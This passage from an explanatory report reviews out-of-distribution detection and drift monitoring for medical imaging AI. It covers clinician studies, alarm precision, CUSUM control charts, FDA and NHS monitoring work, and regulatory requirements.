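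At the second stage, many detectors need the diagnostic model's logits or features, which a hospital may not have if it bought the model as a closed product. The hospital can instead compute features with a separate network. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) describes another option, an ensemble that monitors a brain-bleed detection model case by case without access to the model's internals.

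Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery*, tested a system that withholds measurements. Their surgical robot uses a light-based sensor to measure the distance between its needle and the retina, and a wrong distance could injure the eye. A Mahalanobis detector discards unsuitable signals before a model estimates the distance. In recordings from eyes removed from pigs, the average error stayed almost constant even when the researchers corrupted 90% of the signals. But the detector always discarded exactly the share of signals that they had corrupted, and nobody would know that share during an operation.

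### How clinicians respond to a withheld result

Researchers often assume that when a model abstains, doctors decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians. They chose treatments for hospital patients with severe breathing problems, whose details came from real cases. A model predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have several of these or none.

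Each clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One group saw all the predictions. For the other, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for the conditions on which the software would withhold a prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
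|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent. The share of needed treatments that were missed rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but by 2 points among those who had. The group that had used one also included more physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

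The experiment did not test OOD flags. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and the message did not say that a patient's data were unusual. There appears to be no published study of how clinicians respond to OOD flags.

### How many alarms are right

About 89% of the predictions withheld in that experiment were wrong. OOD alarms in a busy hospital would probably be right much less often. Suppose a service receives 1,000 scans a day, of which 10 are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID scans gives about 50 false alarms among the other 990. If the detector misses half of the OOD scans, it gives five true alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven is right. Checking all 55 alarms at three minutes each would take almost three hours a day.

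The table shows how these numbers change with the threshold for the same detector, assuming ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal variance.

| ID scans accepted | False alarms a day | OOD scans caught, out of 10 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | 6.4 | 6% |
| 95% | 50 | 5.0 | 9% |
| 99% | 10 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 1.8 | 26% |

Even at the strictest threshold, about three in four alarms are false, and the detector misses more than eight of the ten OOD scans. When the detector correctly flags a scan as OOD, the diagnostic model may still give the right answer, as with the brain scans from new scanners described earlier.

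### Drift and control charts

Flagging a single out-of-distribution scan is a different task from detecting drift, which is a change in the stream of scans over time. If a head-scan model receives one liver scan, the error matters for that patient but hardly changes the day's average score. After a scanner update, every scan may score slightly lower without any falling below the threshold for flagging.

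Control charts, a tool from factory quality control, can detect such changes. The simplest kind plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it is more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up small deviations. To detect a fall in the daily average score $x_t$, it computes

$$
S_t = \min(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu + k)
$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ falls below $-h$. Here $\mu$ is the usual mean and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, common settings are $k = \sigma/2$ and $h = 4\sigma$. A second sum detects rises in the same way.

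Suppose the daily average is usually 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so $k = 0.005$ and $h = 0.04$. A scanner update takes effect on day 3.

| Day | Average score | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.895 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.885 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.880 | −0.025 |
| 5 | 0.890 | −0.030 |
| 6 | 0.880 | −0.045 |

The CUSUM chart raises an alarm on day 6. The three-sigma chart does not, because no daily average is below 0.87. A smaller $h$ would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

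### A framework from the FDA

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, use both kinds of chart. Most of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Their framework has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ID images and use it to extract features.
2. Average the features of all the ID images into one reference vector.
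3. Compute each image's cosine similarity to this vector, and find the mean and standard deviation of the similarities for the training images.
4. Flag a new image if its similarity is more than three standard deviations from the mean. To detect drift, average the similarities for each day and plot them on a CUSUM chart.

Cosine similarity generally worked better than the Mahalanobis distance. The CT data were 28-by-28-pixel slices of abdominal scans. Horizontal (axial) slices were ID, and vertical ones were OOD. The ID chest X-rays came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 images.

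The table gives the sensitivity (the share of OOD images flagged) and the specificity (the share of ID images accepted). The last column applies these figures to the service above, where 10 in 1,000 scans are OOD.

| ID images | OOD images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axial CT slices | Other CT slices | 0.985 | 0.884 | 8% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of scan | 0.984 | 0.991 | 52% |
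| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 0.854 | 0.851 | 5% |
| NIH chest X-rays | Chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital | 0.852 | 0.826 | 5% |

The only alarms that would be right about half of the time are the chest X-ray detector's alarms for other kinds of scan, and metadata checks should already stop many of those scans. The CT detector catches nearly all OOD slices but also flags 11.6% of ID slices. If ID similarities followed a normal distribution with the training mean and spread, the three-sigma rule would flag only 0.27% of them. The actual rate is higher probably because new ID images match the reference vector less closely than the training images do. Setting the threshold on held-out images, as conformal methods do, avoids this problem.

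The CT result also depends on advance knowledge of the shift, because the researchers trained the feature network on labelled examples of both kinds of slice. An autoencoder, which learned features without labels, detected only 1.4% of the OOD slices. The chest X-ray network learned only to separate healthy from abnormal images, so that experiment is a fairer test of detecting unforeseen inputs.

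To test drift detection, Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT stream, up to 1% of images were OOD in the first month and 3–5% in the second. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change, while the three-sigma chart raised its first alarm on day 34. When other kinds of scan rose to 2–4% of the chest X-ray stream, the CUSUM chart detected the change on the same day. It also quickly detected an increase in children's X-rays, but it had raised false alarms before that change.

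In these simulations, the drift consists of a few more foreign images each day, many of which the detector would also flag individually. The simulations do not test a small change to every image, for which a chart should be most useful. The paper describes the thresholds as adapting to new data, but its method computes them from the training data. Zamzmi and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and note that an alarm does not reveal the cause of a drift.

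### Live services and simulations

Few published reports cover monitoring in live services, and the two from Montreal and the Mayo Clinic do not describe a learned OOD score. The Mayo Clinic's models run more than 10,000 times a week in total. Cook and colleagues use control charts to track the number of runs, scanner settings and patient characteristics, and the software alerts them when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside the range seen before.

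Staff can take a long time to find the cause of a shift. At the Mayo Clinic, a model that marks arteries in the head and neck often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Specialists reported the failures one by one, but each seemed different until an annual review traced them to large images and thin slices. The team then excluded images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. This metadata rule screens out some unsuitable inputs, as an OOD detector would, but the team wrote it only after the failures.

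Over 13 weeks, clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute rated 14.9% of the returned reports. They gave 140 negative ratings, 19 of them for wrong images or the wrong side of the body. Some of these 19 cases may have involved inputs that the metadata checks should have stopped.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, came closer to using an OOD detector in practice. They installed monitoring software at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain but ran it on old chest X-rays, so the study is a simulation. Some of them work for the company that developed the software. The software extracts features with a separate pretrained network, reduces them to 27 dimensions and measures their squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

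The software flagged 78 of 898 X-rays at one trust. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had quality issues, most often poor positioning. However, they set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' distances, so it would have flagged almost a tenth of them whatever their quality. They also chose the sample to include images with artefacts, which may be rarer in daily work. The second trust's results are missing because the software deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them. A hospital could similarly lose the evidence it needs to investigate an alarm.

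Monitoring of any kind is still uncommon. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Most of their AI projects were not yet fully live, and the most common form of monitoring was to compare past AI results with radiologists' reports by hand. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. No one seems to have published an evaluation of a learned OOD detector that decides which results clinicians see in routine care.

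### What regulators ask for

The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft when the agency planned its work for fiscal year 2026. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reported its publication on 6 January 2025. The 67-page draft covers AI devices from design to maintenance. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, says the draft calls for manufacturers to monitor performance after sale and identify problems such as drift. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places the final version on its B-list of documents the agency intends to publish as resources permit.

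A second FDA document covers changes to AI devices that a manufacturer plans in advance, which could presumably include updates to an OOD threshold. According to the National Law Review, the final version dates from 18 August 2025. FDA guidance makes nonbinding recommendations, so neither document could by itself make an OOD detector compulsory.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and to state the devices' limitations in the instructions for use. The AI Act of 2024 sets similar requirements for high-risk AI, which includes much of the AI in medical devices, but those requirements do not apply yet. Neither law requires an OOD detector. A manufacturer could use one as part of its monitoring, or rely on metadata checks and regular audits of past cases.
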